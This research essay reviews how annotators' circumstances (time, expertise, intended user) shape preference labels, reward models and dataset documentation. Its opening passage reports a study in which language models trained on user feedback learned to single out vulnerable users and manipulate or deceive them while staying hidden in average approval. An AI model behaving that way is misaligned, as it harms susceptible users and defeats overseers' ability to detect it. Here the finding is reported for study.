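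In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom gave positive feedback when manipulated. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else appropriately.

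Such behaviour would be hard to detect from the average approval rate. If manipulation raised approval among those users from 50% to 100%, approval across all users would rise by only one percentage point.

These models used information in the conversation to tell users apart and get more reward, rather than applying a bad habit everywhere. The feedback didn't show that manipulation had produced the approval. Giving a model more information about its users would not correct such feedback, and could make vulnerable users easier to find.

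### The case for ignoring context

A developer could reasonably reply that most comparisons don't depend on context. For example, a correct calculation is better than an incorrect one for nearly any user. Zhang and colleagues found serious disagreement on only a minority of pairs in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Where one answer is better in every context, the theory of hidden context predicts that training will produce the right ranking.

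Preferences can also transfer between settings where people have different aims and instructions, such as voting on mathematics answers and comparing chatbots. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on votes from the mathematics board of Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. It predicted 62.9% of users' choices in a test based on Chatbot Arena, about the same as a model trained on votes from across Stack Exchange (62.8%) and more than ArmoRM, an existing open reward model (60.2%).

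The other part of the reply is that more data will average out whatever context does matter. The same project tested this with about 15 million pairs of forum answers and models of up to 72 billion parameters. More training data steadily improved the models' ability to detect answers with deliberate errors or irrelevant content. It also improved the largest model's results on questions with known correct answers.

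More data also corrected the reward model's bias toward longer answers. Early in training, the model correctly judged 82% of pairs in which people preferred the longer answer, but only 57% of those in which they preferred the shorter one. With more examples, accuracy on the second group rose while accuracy on the first remained stable. Some unwanted biases therefore come from too little training and can be fixed without metadata.

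For subjective preferences, however, more training pairs did not improve predictions of Chatbot Arena users' choices, HelpSteer2 annotators' judgements or GPT-4's preferences. After adjusting for length and formatting, the largest model did better than a smaller one, but more training data still didn't help. The researchers suspect that forum voters and the people who labelled these tests want different things. That fits the theory, in which more anonymous labels make the estimate of a mixture of preferences more precise without showing who wants what. It doesn't prove the theory, because the tests' labels were noisy and the forum votes came from a different setting.

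Le and colleagues' results also suggest that ordinary noise is a smaller problem than a change of dataset. Changing datasets lowered accuracy by 5.22 points, and replacing the training labels with predictions from a much smaller model lowered it by only another 1.15. So the case for ignoring context is fairly strong when annotators are careless or make clear errors, but weak when the best answer depends on the user. It also fails when annotators are misled in the same direction, as Wen and colleagues found after RLHF.

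### The missing experiment

No one seems to have trained the same model on a single set of human judgements with and without their context, then tested both versions where the context had changed. Harris and colleagues did something similar with synthetic feedback, and their shuffled control would work just as well with human labels.

A developer could start with 10,000 prompts and two answers to each. Four annotators, assigned at random, would judge every pair under different conditions. Two would have three minutes and two would have ten, and in each group one would judge for a beginner and the other for a specialist. At Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more per judgement, the 40,000 labels would cost at least $40,000, and probably several times that because the tasks are longer.

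The developer would then train three reward models from the same starting point on the same labels. The first would receive no context, the second would receive correct descriptions of the time limit and user, and the third would receive the same descriptions shuffled among the examples. Training each model several times would show how much the results vary by chance. If the second model outperformed the third, the advantage would come from the information in the descriptions, not from the longer prompts.

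The tests should use new annotators and a different mix of users. For example, if 80% of the training labels were for beginners, most of the test comparisons could be for specialists. Detecting a difference of three percentage points when accuracy is around 65% would take about 4,000 test comparisons per model, or fewer if all the models scored the same pairs. The developer could also leave one combination of circumstances out of training, such as specialists with ten minutes, to see whether the model can handle it when the training data includes each circumstance only separately.

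The developer would also have to train a policy with each reward model, because the reward model's accuracy would not show how the policy behaves. They would then look for behaviours that resulted from the annotators' circumstances, such as brevity learned from rushed judgements or plain language meant for beginners. Only some of the test prompts should describe the user. Evaluators would need plenty of time and, where possible, known correct answers, since otherwise the test would have the same gaps as the training labels.

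If the three versions did equally well on the new users, leaving out these two facts would be harmless, at least for prompts of this kind. If correct context improved the reward model but not the policy, the information would be useful for scoring answers but not obviously worth collecting for training.

Random assignment removes the confounding that occurs when users judge answers to their own prompts, so measuring the effect of that confounding requires a separate comparison. A company with a chat application could ask consenting users to judge answers to their own questions and to strangers' questions. It could then train one reward model on each set of judgments and test both on a population with different reasons for asking.

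## What would have to be recorded, and who records it now?

In the experiment proposed above, the developer knows each annotator's time limit and intended user because the developer sets them. In ordinary annotation work, someone has to record such facts and keep them attached to the label. Most documentation describes a dataset as a whole, so it doesn't record them for each label.

### Describing a dataset and recording a label

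Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 judgements of answers about children's medicines, and its documentation states that clinicians made 30% of them. The more cautious answer won 48% of the comparisons. If clinicians chose it with probability $x$ and everyone else with probability $y$, the developer knows only that

$$0.3x + 0.7y = 0.48.$$

The equation fits equally well if clinicians chose the cautious answer 90% of the time and the others 30%, or if clinicians chose it 20% of the time and the others 60%. If a column showed which judgements came from clinicians, the developer could count how often each group chose the cautious answer.

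To learn how preferences depend on context, a reward model needs context that varies from label to label. If a developer put the sentence "clinicians made 30% of these judgements" in front of every training example, the model couldn't use it to explain why one label differs from another, because the sentence would be the same each time.

Merging several datasets is a partial exception, because each dataset's description then serves as a rough record for its labels. But datasets usually differ in many ways at once, as in Le and colleagues' comparison, so the model can't learn which difference mattered.

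### Three documentation schemes

The best-known scheme is *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018), which borrows its idea from the electronics industry, where every component has a sheet describing its properties and recommended uses. Its questions cover everything from a dataset's purpose to its maintenance, including who collected the data, how much they were paid, and whether the creators saved the raw data as well as the processed version. A full answer about the raw data would show whether the individual votes behind a merged label still exist.

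Gebru and colleagues state that datasheets are not meant for tracking the provenance or versions of data. They also want dataset creators to fill in datasheets by hand, because the effort makes them think about their choices. But a record for every label would have to be filled in automatically, since nobody could complete 100,000 of them by hand.

McMillan-Major and Bender (2024), in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*, ask for more about the annotators, including their age, first language and relevant training. They ask for the same information about the people who wrote the annotation guidelines, along with links to the guidelines and measures of annotator agreement. They also ask about the intended audience of the language in the dataset. For a chatbot prompt, that would be the audience its writer had in mind, not the user an annotator imagines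 when judging the answer.

The third scheme, *CrowdWorkSheets*, is specific to paid online annotation. Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) ask developers to record the precise instructions, their assumptions about annotators, and how individual answers relate to the final labels. In their invented example, annotators rate the toxicity of tweets without seeing the surrounding conversation. The developers acknowledge that annotators may imagine the missing conversation, but don't ask them what they imagined.

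| Context | Datasheets | Data Statements | CrowdWorkSheets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators' background | Who took part, and their pay | Demographics and training, by group | Selection criteria and group statistics |
| Instructions | No specific question | Link to the guidelines | Exact wording |
| Time per judgement | No specific question | No specific question | No specific question |
| What the annotator saw | No specific question | No specific question | No specific question |
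| User the answer was for | No specific question | No specific question | Only the communities a model may affect |
| Stakes | No specific question | No specific question | Only risks to the annotators |
| Votes before merging | Whether the raw data survive | Agreement measures | How votes became labels |

A careful author could add most of the missing facts in a free-text answer, but those facts would still describe the whole dataset. Two of the schemes discourage linking such facts to individual annotators or responses, to protect privacy. McMillan-Major and Bender advise reporting demographics for the dataset rather than for each annotator, and the developers in Díaz and colleagues' example take steps to stop anyone linking responses to demographic information.

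### PRISM, a dataset that keeps the link

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) linked every score to a profile of the person who gave it, using a code derived from that person's worker number. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, 1,396 of whom then talked with 21 language models. These participants wrote their own prompts, rated up to four replies to the first one, and continued with the model they had rated highest. The published data contain 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored replies.

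| Level | Fields |
|---|---|
| Participant | Code; age, gender, ethnicity and religion; education, employment and marital status; English proficiency; countries of birth and residence; experience with language models; description of own values; instructions for an ideal AI; importance of various AI behaviours |
| Conversation | Code; type (free choice, personal values or controversy); full text; ratings of the best first reply on seven qualities; importance of the same qualities in choosing it; written feedback; time of completion; duration |
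| Reply | Code; prompt; text; model and provider; turn; score from 1 to 100; whether it was the highest rated |

PRISM also solves the problem of the imagined user, because participants judged replies to their own questions. The codebook gives the wording of the questions participants were asked, including the instruction to use subjective judgement because no answer was right or wrong. Attacks on the website interrupted some sessions on 28 November and 1 December 2023, and the recorded completion times help researchers find conversations that may have been affected.

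Other facts are missing or too coarse. The average conversation took 9.3 minutes and included 8.5 scored replies, but that time includes writing prompts and waiting for the models, so it doesn't show how long a person considered each reply. Participants gave reasons only for their first choice in each conversation, although they made 3.4 choices on average. The profile gives a person's education but not whether they know anything about the subject of the conversation. The replies are numbered randomly rather than by their place on the screen, so researchers can't use the numbers to check whether people favoured a particular position.

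PRISM remains unusual. Two years later, *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalized training, used it again and noted that few datasets have the features such research needs. MultiPref, for example, records whether each annotator is an expert or a crowdworker but has no profiles comparable to PRISM's.

### A minimal record for one label

A developer who wants to train on context can do so with far fewer fields than PRISM has. The record below describes the nurse's judgement of the two paracetamol answers. Details that didn't appear earlier are invented.

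| Field | Example value | How the developer gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator code | N-0417 | Software log |
| Relevant qualification | Children's nurse; checked by the platform | Asked once per annotator |
| Time allowed and used | 240 seconds; 212 seconds | Project setting; software log |
| Guideline version | 3 | Project setting |
| Material shown | Prompt and both answers, A on the left; no reference material | Software log; project setting |
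| Intended user | Parent of a toddler; assumed by the annotator | Project brief, or one question |
| Stated stakes | Label will train a public chatbot; no instructions about medical risk | Project brief |
| Confidence | High | One click |
| Reason | B could be dangerous for a small child | Short comment |

The note "assumed by the annotator" matters because a user the nurse imagined is different evidence from one the project described to her. McMillan-Major and Bender advise stating when information is unknown, which is useful here too because an empty field could mean that the nurse imagined nobody, that she skipped the question, or that the form never included it.

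Five of these facts take almost no effort to keep: the annotator code, the time allowed, the time used, the guideline version and what was on the screen. Annotation software needs most of them to pay people and display the task, so the developer mainly has to ask the platform to export the columns and then leave them in the file. If nobody stored the guideline version, the developer can usually work it out from the submission date and a list of dates when the guidelines changed. The annotator code also allows the consistency checks that Ghafouri and colleagues propose, provided the project repeats some items.

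Recording each annotator's qualification takes one question. In PRISM, participants who rated replies gave about 49 scores each on average, and one profile per person covered all of that person's scores. But a qualification describes the annotator and shouldn't be used as a quality score. Díaz and colleagues cite a study in which medical experts were more likely than other people to wrongly mark a medical relationship as stated in a text, because they already knew it was true.

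The developer also has to keep a separate record of each judgement, including those that disagree with the majority. If three people's scores are merged into one label, the developer needs three records, because no single qualification, time or intended user applies to the merged label.

### What developers disclose

Developers may record much of this privately, but public documents can't show how many do. None of the system card passages described earlier links individual labels to their circumstances.

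The main attempt to measure disclosure across companies is the annual Foundation Model Transparency Index (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). The December 2025 edition scored 13 companies on 100 indicators (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, project website, 2025). Seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Meta, submitted their own reports. The index team had to prepare reports for the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025).

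*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that developers scored an average of 37 out of 100 in the first edition, in October 2023, which included an indicator for whether they disclose data workers' wages. The average later rose to 58 and then fell to 40, according to FoxxeLabs' *Stanford AI Index 2026* (2026). It may have fallen partly because the 2025 edition made several indicators stricter and added four companies. Each score also covers many subjects, from training data to the effects of released models, so a company could score well without revealing anything about annotators' working conditions.

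The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training, partly to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights. The European Commission's template for the summary, issued in July 2025, divides this content by source, such as public datasets, private datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data. A provider could complete the template correctly without stating how much time annotators had or which guidelines they followed.

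Models that anyone can download are no better documented in this respect. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Public disclosure may not improve soon. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) observes that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure, although it covers the effects of models after release rather than their training data.

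### Privacy and surveillance

A few harmless-looking facts can identify an annotator. Suppose a platform has 3,000 annotators and 5% of them are clinicians. If one clinician in ten lives in a certain region and one in five of those is in a certain age group, only three people match all three facts. The annotator code makes a leak worse, because anyone who identifies an annotator from one label can then find all of that person's other judgements.

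Kirk and colleagues obtained consent, replaced worker numbers with codes, searched the text for personal information and prohibited attempts to identify participants. The automatic search flagged 167 texts written by participants, but inspection showed that all were false alarms. They still warn that someone could identify participants, whose conversations cover subjects such as abortion, religion and disputes at work.

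Most of PRISM's profile would be unnecessary for a reward model that judges medical answers. The developer could keep "clinician: yes" with each label and leave age, religion and country out of the training file. The platform could keep the list that connects annotators' codes to names. McMillan-Major and Bender's advice concerns what a project reports, so a developer could publish group statistics and still use individual records internally, but outside researchers then couldn't check whether the records improved the model. Deleting the codes would disadvantage annotators, because a developer needs some link between people and labels to remove the data of someone who withdraws.

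Time logs create a different danger, because a platform could use them to punish slow workers. Díaz and colleagues cite a survey in which 94% of crowdworkers had done work that was rejected or unpaid. Rejections often resulted from unclear instructions, and workers had little chance to object. Logging could also change the behaviour it is meant to record, because workers who expect a penalty for being slow will hurry, and those who expect one for being fast may leave the page open after they have decided.

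A developer could reduce this risk by storing time in broad bands, telling annotators how it will use the bands, and contractually barring the platform from using them to set pay. Annotators would still have to trust the platform, which needs the exact times to calculate the bands. If they don't, recording only the time allowed for each task is safer and still distinguishes a three-minute task from a ten-minute one.

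Even an accurate time log can overstate how long someone spent on a conversation. The longest conversation in PRISM was logged at 286 minutes, because some participants left and came back later.

### Cost, secrecy and false answers

Fields that annotators fill in themselves add to the cost of labelling. Suppose naming the intended user, stating confidence and typing a short reason take 30 seconds in total, and annotators earn $20 an hour. That adds about 17 cents to each judgement, or about $17,000 for 100,000 judgements. If a judgement otherwise takes four minutes, the annotation bill rises by 12.5%. Asking for these answers on only one judgement in ten would cut the extra cost to about $1,700, but most labels would lack them.

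PRISM participants earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average, so their pay came to roughly £16,000 in total, or 23 pence per scored reply, including time for the survey and feedback. This excludes platform fees, software and the researchers' work. Specialists would cost much more than general crowdworkers.

The extra expense is worthwhile only if the context improves the model enough, and nobody has measured that improvement well. Meta found that preference strength stopped being useful as training grew, which is a reason not to pay to collect every field at once. The logged fields are a sensible start because a developer can test their value before paying for more.

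A company can keep better records for its own use even if trade secrecy gives it a good reason not to publish its labels. It could also publish the list of fields it records, and the share of labels that include each field, without revealing any prompts or preferences. McMillan-Major and Bender recommend making documentation public whenever possible, even when the dataset is not. The conflict between developers and vendors is harder to resolve, because a vendor's knowledge of its workers is part of what it sells. If the vendor supplied a code for each worker and a verified qualification, the developer would have most of what training needs without learning whom the vendor employs.

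The hardest objection is that annotators' reports may be false. Someone might claim to be a clinician to get better-paid work, or invent a respectable reason for a careless choice. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that participants may not have reported their preferences honestly. Some may have given a bad model the highest score because its more offensive or controversial replies made the rest of the conversation more interesting.

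A partly false field can still be useful. In the example at the start, suppose clinicians choose the cautious answer 90% of the time and others 30%, but a fifth of the people who claim to be clinicians are not. The claimed clinicians then choose it

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.78$$

of the time. The gap between the groups shrinks from 60 to 48 percentage points, assuming that the false clinicians judge like everyone else and nobody hides a real qualification. The developer would underestimate the effect of expertise but still see its direction. The error is more serious if people who lie about their qualifications also choose differently, for instance because they rush.

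People's reasons for choosing a reply are harder to check than their qualifications. In PRISM, the qualities participants gave as reasons for choosing a reply correlated strongly with how well they thought the reply did on those qualities, except for safety. Both sets of answers correlated only weakly with what the same people had called important in the survey. Participants may have applied different standards to different conversations, which would make the reasons informative, or they may have liked a reply and then credited it with every good quality. Kirk and colleagues mention the task's design and differences between models and conversations as other possible explanations.

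Annotators can also have an AI model write their reasons. Kirk and colleagues asked participants not to do this, then inspected 100 of their texts and judged that none came from a model. They collected those texts in late 2023, when participants had weaker models to write with. A developer today could ask for a few words instead of a paragraph, so that annotators gain less from using a model. The developer could also mark each field as logged, checked or self-reported so that training can treat them differently.

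## Can a model be trained on the context as well as the label?

A developer who has kept a record of the nurse's judgement can use it in two ways. The first, conditioning, gives the reward model the context as input, along with the prompt and the answer. The second uses the record only to change how training treats each label, for example by counting quick choices as strong preferences.

### Two ways to be wrong

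Conditioning on context helps only if the model has the right context and can use it to compare answers correctly. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) separate these two problems in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*. Their model first chooses a context and then compares the answers for that context. They prove an upper limit on the total error, with one part for each step.

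Let $p(z \mid x)$ be the probability of context $z$ given the prompt $x$, and let $\Delta_z$ be how much better answer A is than answer B in that context. On average, A is better by

$$\Delta = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\,\Delta_z.$$

The model has its own estimates of both quantities, $\hat p$ and $\hat\Delta_z$, which give it an average of $\hat\Delta$. Adding and subtracting $\sum_z p(z \mid x)\,\hat\Delta_z$ splits the error in two:

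$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\big[\Delta_z - \hat\Delta_z\big] + \sum_z \hat\Delta_z\big[p(z \mid x) - \hat p(z \mid x)\big].$$

The size of a sum is never more than the sum of the sizes, so

$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \le \sum_z p(z \mid x)\,|\Delta_z - \hat\Delta_z| + \sum_z |\hat\Delta_z|\,|p(z \mid x) - \hat p(z \mid x)|.$$

The first sum on the right measures the model's error in comparing the answers when it is given the context, and the second measures its error in predicting the context.

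Suppose 70% of the people who ask about paracetamol have a toddler and 30% have a teenager. Answer A, which asks for the child's weight, is better by 3 for a toddler and worse by 1 for a teenager, so it is better by 1.8 on average. The model underestimates the danger to toddlers, so it estimates A's advantage for them as 2. It also estimates that only 40% of the children are toddlers. Its estimate of A's average advantage is therefore $0.4 \times 2 + 0.6 \times (-1) = 0.2$, which is 1.6 too low. Of this error, 0.7 comes from the wrong estimate of how good the answers are and 0.9 from the wrong estimate of who is asking.

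In this example the limit equals the actual error. It can also be far too high, because mistakes may cancel out. If A were better by 2 for every child, a wrong guess about the child's age would do no harm, but the second sum would still be positive. A version for a single true context $c$, where the model assumes $\hat c$, avoids this problem:

$$|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c| + |\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}|.$$

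Here the second part is zero whenever the wrong context leads to the same comparison.

A developer can choose how much the context contains. With no context, all the error comes from comparing the answers. At the other extreme, the context could be "the preferred answer is A", which makes the comparison trivial, but the model then has to work out which answer is preferred in order to guess the context. Useful contexts fall between these extremes, such as a description of a user that applies to many prompts.

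The limit shows that if a model compares answers accurately in every context, the developer only has to find the right context. An annotator could help by writing down who the intended user is instead of ranking more answers. The limit doesn't prove that conditioning reduces the error.

### Answers that trade places

To test whether models use a stated context, Pitis and colleagues built a dataset of more than 20,000 examples in which which answer is better depends only on the context. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first answer covers vitamins and the history of Hawaiian pizza, and the second covers sales and supply chains. The first should win if the criterion is verified nutritional and historical facts, and the second should win if it is the effect on the food industry. A second version of the dataset replaces the criterion with a scenario, such as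 a student writing for a nutrition class or preparing for a business competition.

The table shows how often several models chose the right answer. The fine-tuned model is the Mistral reward model after further training on the reversal data and some ordinary preference data.

| Model | No context | With criterion | With scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51.8% | 67.9% | 63.4% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
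| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Mistral reward model | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| Fine-tuned Mistral reward model | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |

Models score near chance without context by design, because each answer in a pair has a context that favours it. The gains show that models can use a written context and that training helps them infer what a scenario implies.

However, GPT-4 Turbo generated the data, and the researchers wanted to avoid ambiguous examples, accepting that this made the right answer easy to see once the context was known. People who judged 100 examples of each version agreed with the labels 97% and 95% of the time, so the labels are sound. But real annotators' circumstances rarely make the better answer so clear. On an older dataset with written criteria, where the better answer was usually clear without them, adding the criterion raised the fine-tuned model's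 accuracy only from 91.3% to 91.9%.

The most realistic test used 1,000 comparisons by Chatbot Arena users, who had not recorded any context. When GPT-4 inferred a context from the prompt and the two answers, the fine-tuned model's accuracy rose from 77.2% to 78.1%. When GPT-4 was also given the user's choice, accuracy rose to 90.9%. A context written with that information can reveal the choice, so 90.9% is an optimistic estimate of the accuracy with the true context. The 0.9-point gain is a better indication of what a developer can expect without recorded context.

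Models also sometimes failed to use the context they were given. In one test, Pitis and colleagues instructed them to rate poor responses higher. GPT-4 Turbo normally agreed with 72% of the Chatbot Arena choices, so its agreement should have fallen to about 28% under this instruction, but it fell only to 39%. UltraRM, a reward model trained without written contexts, fell only from 77% to 72%. The fine-tuned model fell from 77% to 52%, close to chance, so it no longer followed its usual preferences but had not reversed them.

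So a developer who adds a column of context to the training file can't assume the reward model will use it. The model had to use the context in the reversal data because nothing else predicted the label. With ordinary preference data, it can predict most labels without the context if the same answer wins in most contexts.

### A profile from a few choices

Writing a context for every prompt takes a lot of work, but facts about a person can apply to all their judgements. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo relabel the test set as five invented users would judge it. They then gave GPT-4 Turbo a few of each user's choices, asked it to write a profile of that user, and passed the profile to the fine-tuned reward model.

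Without a profile, the reward model agreed with the users' choices 52.8% of the time. Agreement rose to 63.7% with a profile based on two choices, 69.6% with eight and 76.2% with 32. With the profile that had produced the labels, agreement was 80.3%. The gains were largest for two users whose tastes conflicted with the model's defaults. For one of them, agreement rose from 31.3% to 76.4%.

For another user, 32 choices raised agreement only from 53.0% to 60.5%. GPT-4 Turbo also played the users and then guessed their profiles, so it may have recognized patterns in its own choices. People who contradict themselves would be harder to describe. Even so, the result suggests an easy way to use the platform's worker number. A profile based on the nurse's earlier choices might show her caution about doses even if nobody had recorded her profession.

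### Reward models that read instructions

Developers already write down one kind of context, the guideline for what annotators should reward. Newer reward models can take such text directly as input. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter model that takes a written principle, a prompt and a list of answers. It writes out its reasoning, then scores and ranks the answers by how well they follow the principle.

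The researchers wrote 200 principles about qualities such as tone, structure and logic. They used 150 for training and kept 50 for testing, so the model had to apply principles it had never seen. Other AI models wrote the answers, and four stronger models ranked them. Two people then checked each test ranking, and the researchers kept only the rankings both people accepted.

RewardAnything ordered 81.9% of the test pairs correctly, about as many as GPT-4.1 (82.5%). When Yu and colleagues removed the principles from both training and testing, the figure fell to 67.4%. That is still well above chance, probably because an answer that follows one principle well is often a better answer overall. A good conventional reward model reached 71.4%, so RewardAnything's lead over it was about ten points, smaller than the drop from removing the principles.

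A principle can also correct a habit that a model might otherwise learn from labels. In the hardest pairs on RM-Bench, the reward model test mentioned earlier, one answer is short and correct and the other is detailed and wrong. Given a principle that put accuracy above style and length, RewardAnything got 84.4% of these right, compared with 76.7% for the next best model. The other models received the same principle, so the gap reflects both how well each model used it and how well each spotted errors.

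Such a model still depends on someone writing good principles. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), language models scored barely better with principles they wrote for themselves, but clearly better with filtered principles. On a difficult set of chat comparisons, the filtered principles raised one model's accuracy from 75.9% to 77.8% and another's from 64.0% to 68.0%.

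Giving the nurse's guideline to a reward model should recover one kind of lost context, but the evidence comes from labels by AI judges, which were given the principle and applied it to every answer. A human annotator may misread the guideline or overrule it, as the nurse arguably did when she put safety before convenience. A reward model trained as if her label followed version three of the guideline would then learn something false about that version.

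### What a pause can reveal

Some records are more useful for adjusting the training than as input. Response time is the best example. Psychologists often describe a choice as a process in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold for one option. If one option is much better, the evidence reaches the threshold quickly. If the two are close, it wanders for longer. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a simple version of this drift-diffusion model. Let $r$ be the difference in value between the options, $Y$ the choice (+1 or −1), and $T$ the time spent deciding. With the threshold set to 1,

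$$P(Y = 1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2r}}, \qquad E[T] = \frac{\tanh(r)}{r}, \qquad r = \frac{E[Y]}{E[T]}.$$

The left formula is the Bradley-Terry model with the difference doubled. The right formula gives the strength of the preference from choices and times together.

Decision times are most informative when the choice is nearly certain. People choose the better option 99.75% of the time when the difference is 3, and nearly always when it is 5. Even at a difference of 3, a developer would need about 400 choices to expect one of the worse option. But the average decision time falls by 40%, from 0.33 to 0.20 units, as the difference grows from 3 to 5.

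Sawarni and colleagues built this relationship into a training loss designed to tolerate errors in the estimated times. The trained reward model takes only the prompt and the answer as input, so using it requires no response times. In their tests, it learned more accurate scores than a model trained on choices alone. But they generated the response times with the same drift-diffusion model, even in the test with real images, so the results show how useful the times would be if people behaved exactly as that model describes.

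Annotators who compare chatbot answers spend much of their time reading, so a nurse who takes 90 seconds over two long answers may have a stronger preference than one who takes 20 seconds over two short ones. Some people also read faster than others. *ResponseRank* accounts for differences between people by using only the order of response times within each annotator's judgements. Its loss trains the model to give quicker choices larger score gaps.

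For a group of comparisons ranked from strongest to weakest, let $s_j$ be the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one in comparison $j$. The method maximizes

$$\prod_{j=1}^{k} \frac{e^{s_j}}{1 + \sum_{l=j}^{k} e^{s_l}}.$$

With a single comparison, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose the nurse made one choice in 20 seconds and another, on texts of similar length, in 90. If the reward model's gaps are 2 for the quick choice and 1 for the slow one, the loss is 0.72. If the gaps are reversed, the loss is 1.53. Ordinary training would give a loss of 0.44 in both cases, because it ignores which choice was quicker.

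The method can use any measure of preference strength in place of response time. On MultiPref, the researchers tried response times, how strong the annotators said their preferences were, and agreement among the four annotators who compared each pair. They tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark from outside the training data, and repeated the training 30 times.

Ranking pairs by agreement across the whole dataset, instead of within one annotator's work, improved accuracy by 3.0 percentage points over ordinary training. It also matched ordinary training's final result with about 30% fewer pairs. Using stated preference strength added 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. That small gain is consistent with Meta's decision to drop its margin for preference strength in Llama 3.

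Real response times from MultiPref gave no useful signal. Its annotators also had to rate separate qualities and justify their choices, and the researchers suspect that the recorded times mostly reflected this extra work. If so, a platform that uses time to measure the strength of a preference should log when the annotator picks an answer, before any other question appears. Until someone tests this, the case for using response times in language-model training rests on simulation.

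Developers can apply the agreement result more simply, by keeping the four votes separate, which requires no new questions for the annotators. Merging the votes into one label discards the level of agreement, which was the signal that helped most.

### Adapting to someone new

Profiles let a reward model adjust to a new person after a few choices. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) studies a version without the written profile. A transformer, the kind of network behind language models, takes some of a person's earlier comparisons as input and predicts the next one without retraining.

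They prove that a simplified, single-layer transformer can fail at this when it is given only which option won, even with unlimited examples. It averages the person's choices and multiplies the result by fixed weights from training, but the average doesn't grow in proportion to the strength of a preference. With one feature that always differs by 1 between the options, a preference of strength 1 gives an average of 0.46, while a preference of strength 4 gives 0.96. A multiplier that correctly estimates the first preference would put the second at 2.1 instead of 4. With several features, such errors can distort their relative importance and so change the predicted choice.

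Under the drift-diffusion model, the average choice divided by the average response time is proportional to the strength of the preference. Using this ratio removes the problem, so the fixed weights suit everyone.

Sun and colleagues' proof covers only the simplified network, although they describe adaptation from choices alone as fundamentally impossible. If choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, a developer can recover the new person's preferences by fitting a separate model to enough of their comparisons. Response times make a simple kind of adaptation work, but they aren't the only way to adapt to a new person.

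Their experiments also included GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. On artificial data, it predicted 92.5% of choices by people like those in its training data and 69.4% of choices by people with different preferences. With response times, it predicted 90.5% and 87.5%, so accuracy fell by 2 points for the first group and rose by about 18 for the second.

They found a smaller gain in data from a real experiment, in which 42 people chose between pairs of foods. Given 16 earlier choices, the model correctly predicted 63.1% of choices by people it had not trained on, and 70.5% when it also had their response times. With only four earlier choices, the gain was 2.4 points. This shows that real response times can help when people choose between two simple options by pressing a button. It doesn't contradict the result on MultiPref, where annotators read long texts and filled in forms.

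### One model for every annotator

If a developer has many labels from each annotator, a model can learn to predict each person's labels separately. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) did this for online comments rated for toxicity. The user specifies the makeup of a jury, for example six men and six women. The system draws annotators who fit the description, predicts how each would rate the comment, and combines the predictions. It repeats this with many juries of the same makeup to reduce the effect of chance.

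When 18 moderators of online communities chose juries, they included 2.9 times as many non-white jurors and 31.5 times as many non-binary jurors as the original dataset would have supplied. The chosen juries changed the verdict on 14% of comments. The system's average error in predicting the jurors' individual ratings was 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a model trained on merged ratings. Its error in predicting the merged ratings was also lower, at 0.27 compared with 0.41, so modeling the annotators separately was useful even for a developer who wanted only the average.

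A developer could use the same approach to judge the paracetamol answers with a jury of clinicians and then their tone with a jury of parents. But a jury can only include people whose labels the system was trained on. It would be more convenient to describe a new person by age, gender and education and have the model infer the rest.

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, found that training a model on the context as well as the label hardly works. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 people rated texts for qualities such as politeness, offensiveness and safety. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict each person's rating from the text alone, the text and the person's demographics (age, gender, race and education), or the text and an arbitrary number identifying the person.

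For people whose other ratings were in the training data, the demographic facts improved predictions somewhat, and the identifying number improved them much more. Using both was not substantially better than using the number alone. For new people, neither meaningfully improved predictions over using the text alone.

An identifying number can't help a model predict the labels of someone new. Demographic facts should have helped if the model had learned how groups differ. Orlikowski and colleagues found that these facts mainly improved predictions for annotators whose combination of them was unique and therefore identified them as individuals. A developer who collects such facts may therefore take on the privacy risk described earlier for little benefit.

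This evidence is strong for predicting individuals' judgments from broad demographic categories, and the result held on all five datasets. It is much weaker evidence about expertise or the intended user, which bear directly on whether an answer is good. The study also used ratings of single texts instead of comparisons between chatbot answers. Demographic facts may still help estimate a whole group's judgments, as the research on offensive text suggested. For predicting an individual's judgments, a few of that person's own choices look more promising than demographic facts.

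### Which context should the developer assume?

A context-aware reward model needs a context each time it scores an answer. During its own training, that context comes from the annotation record. When the developer later uses the reward model to train a policy on new prompts, there is no annotator, so someone has to decide what context to enter.

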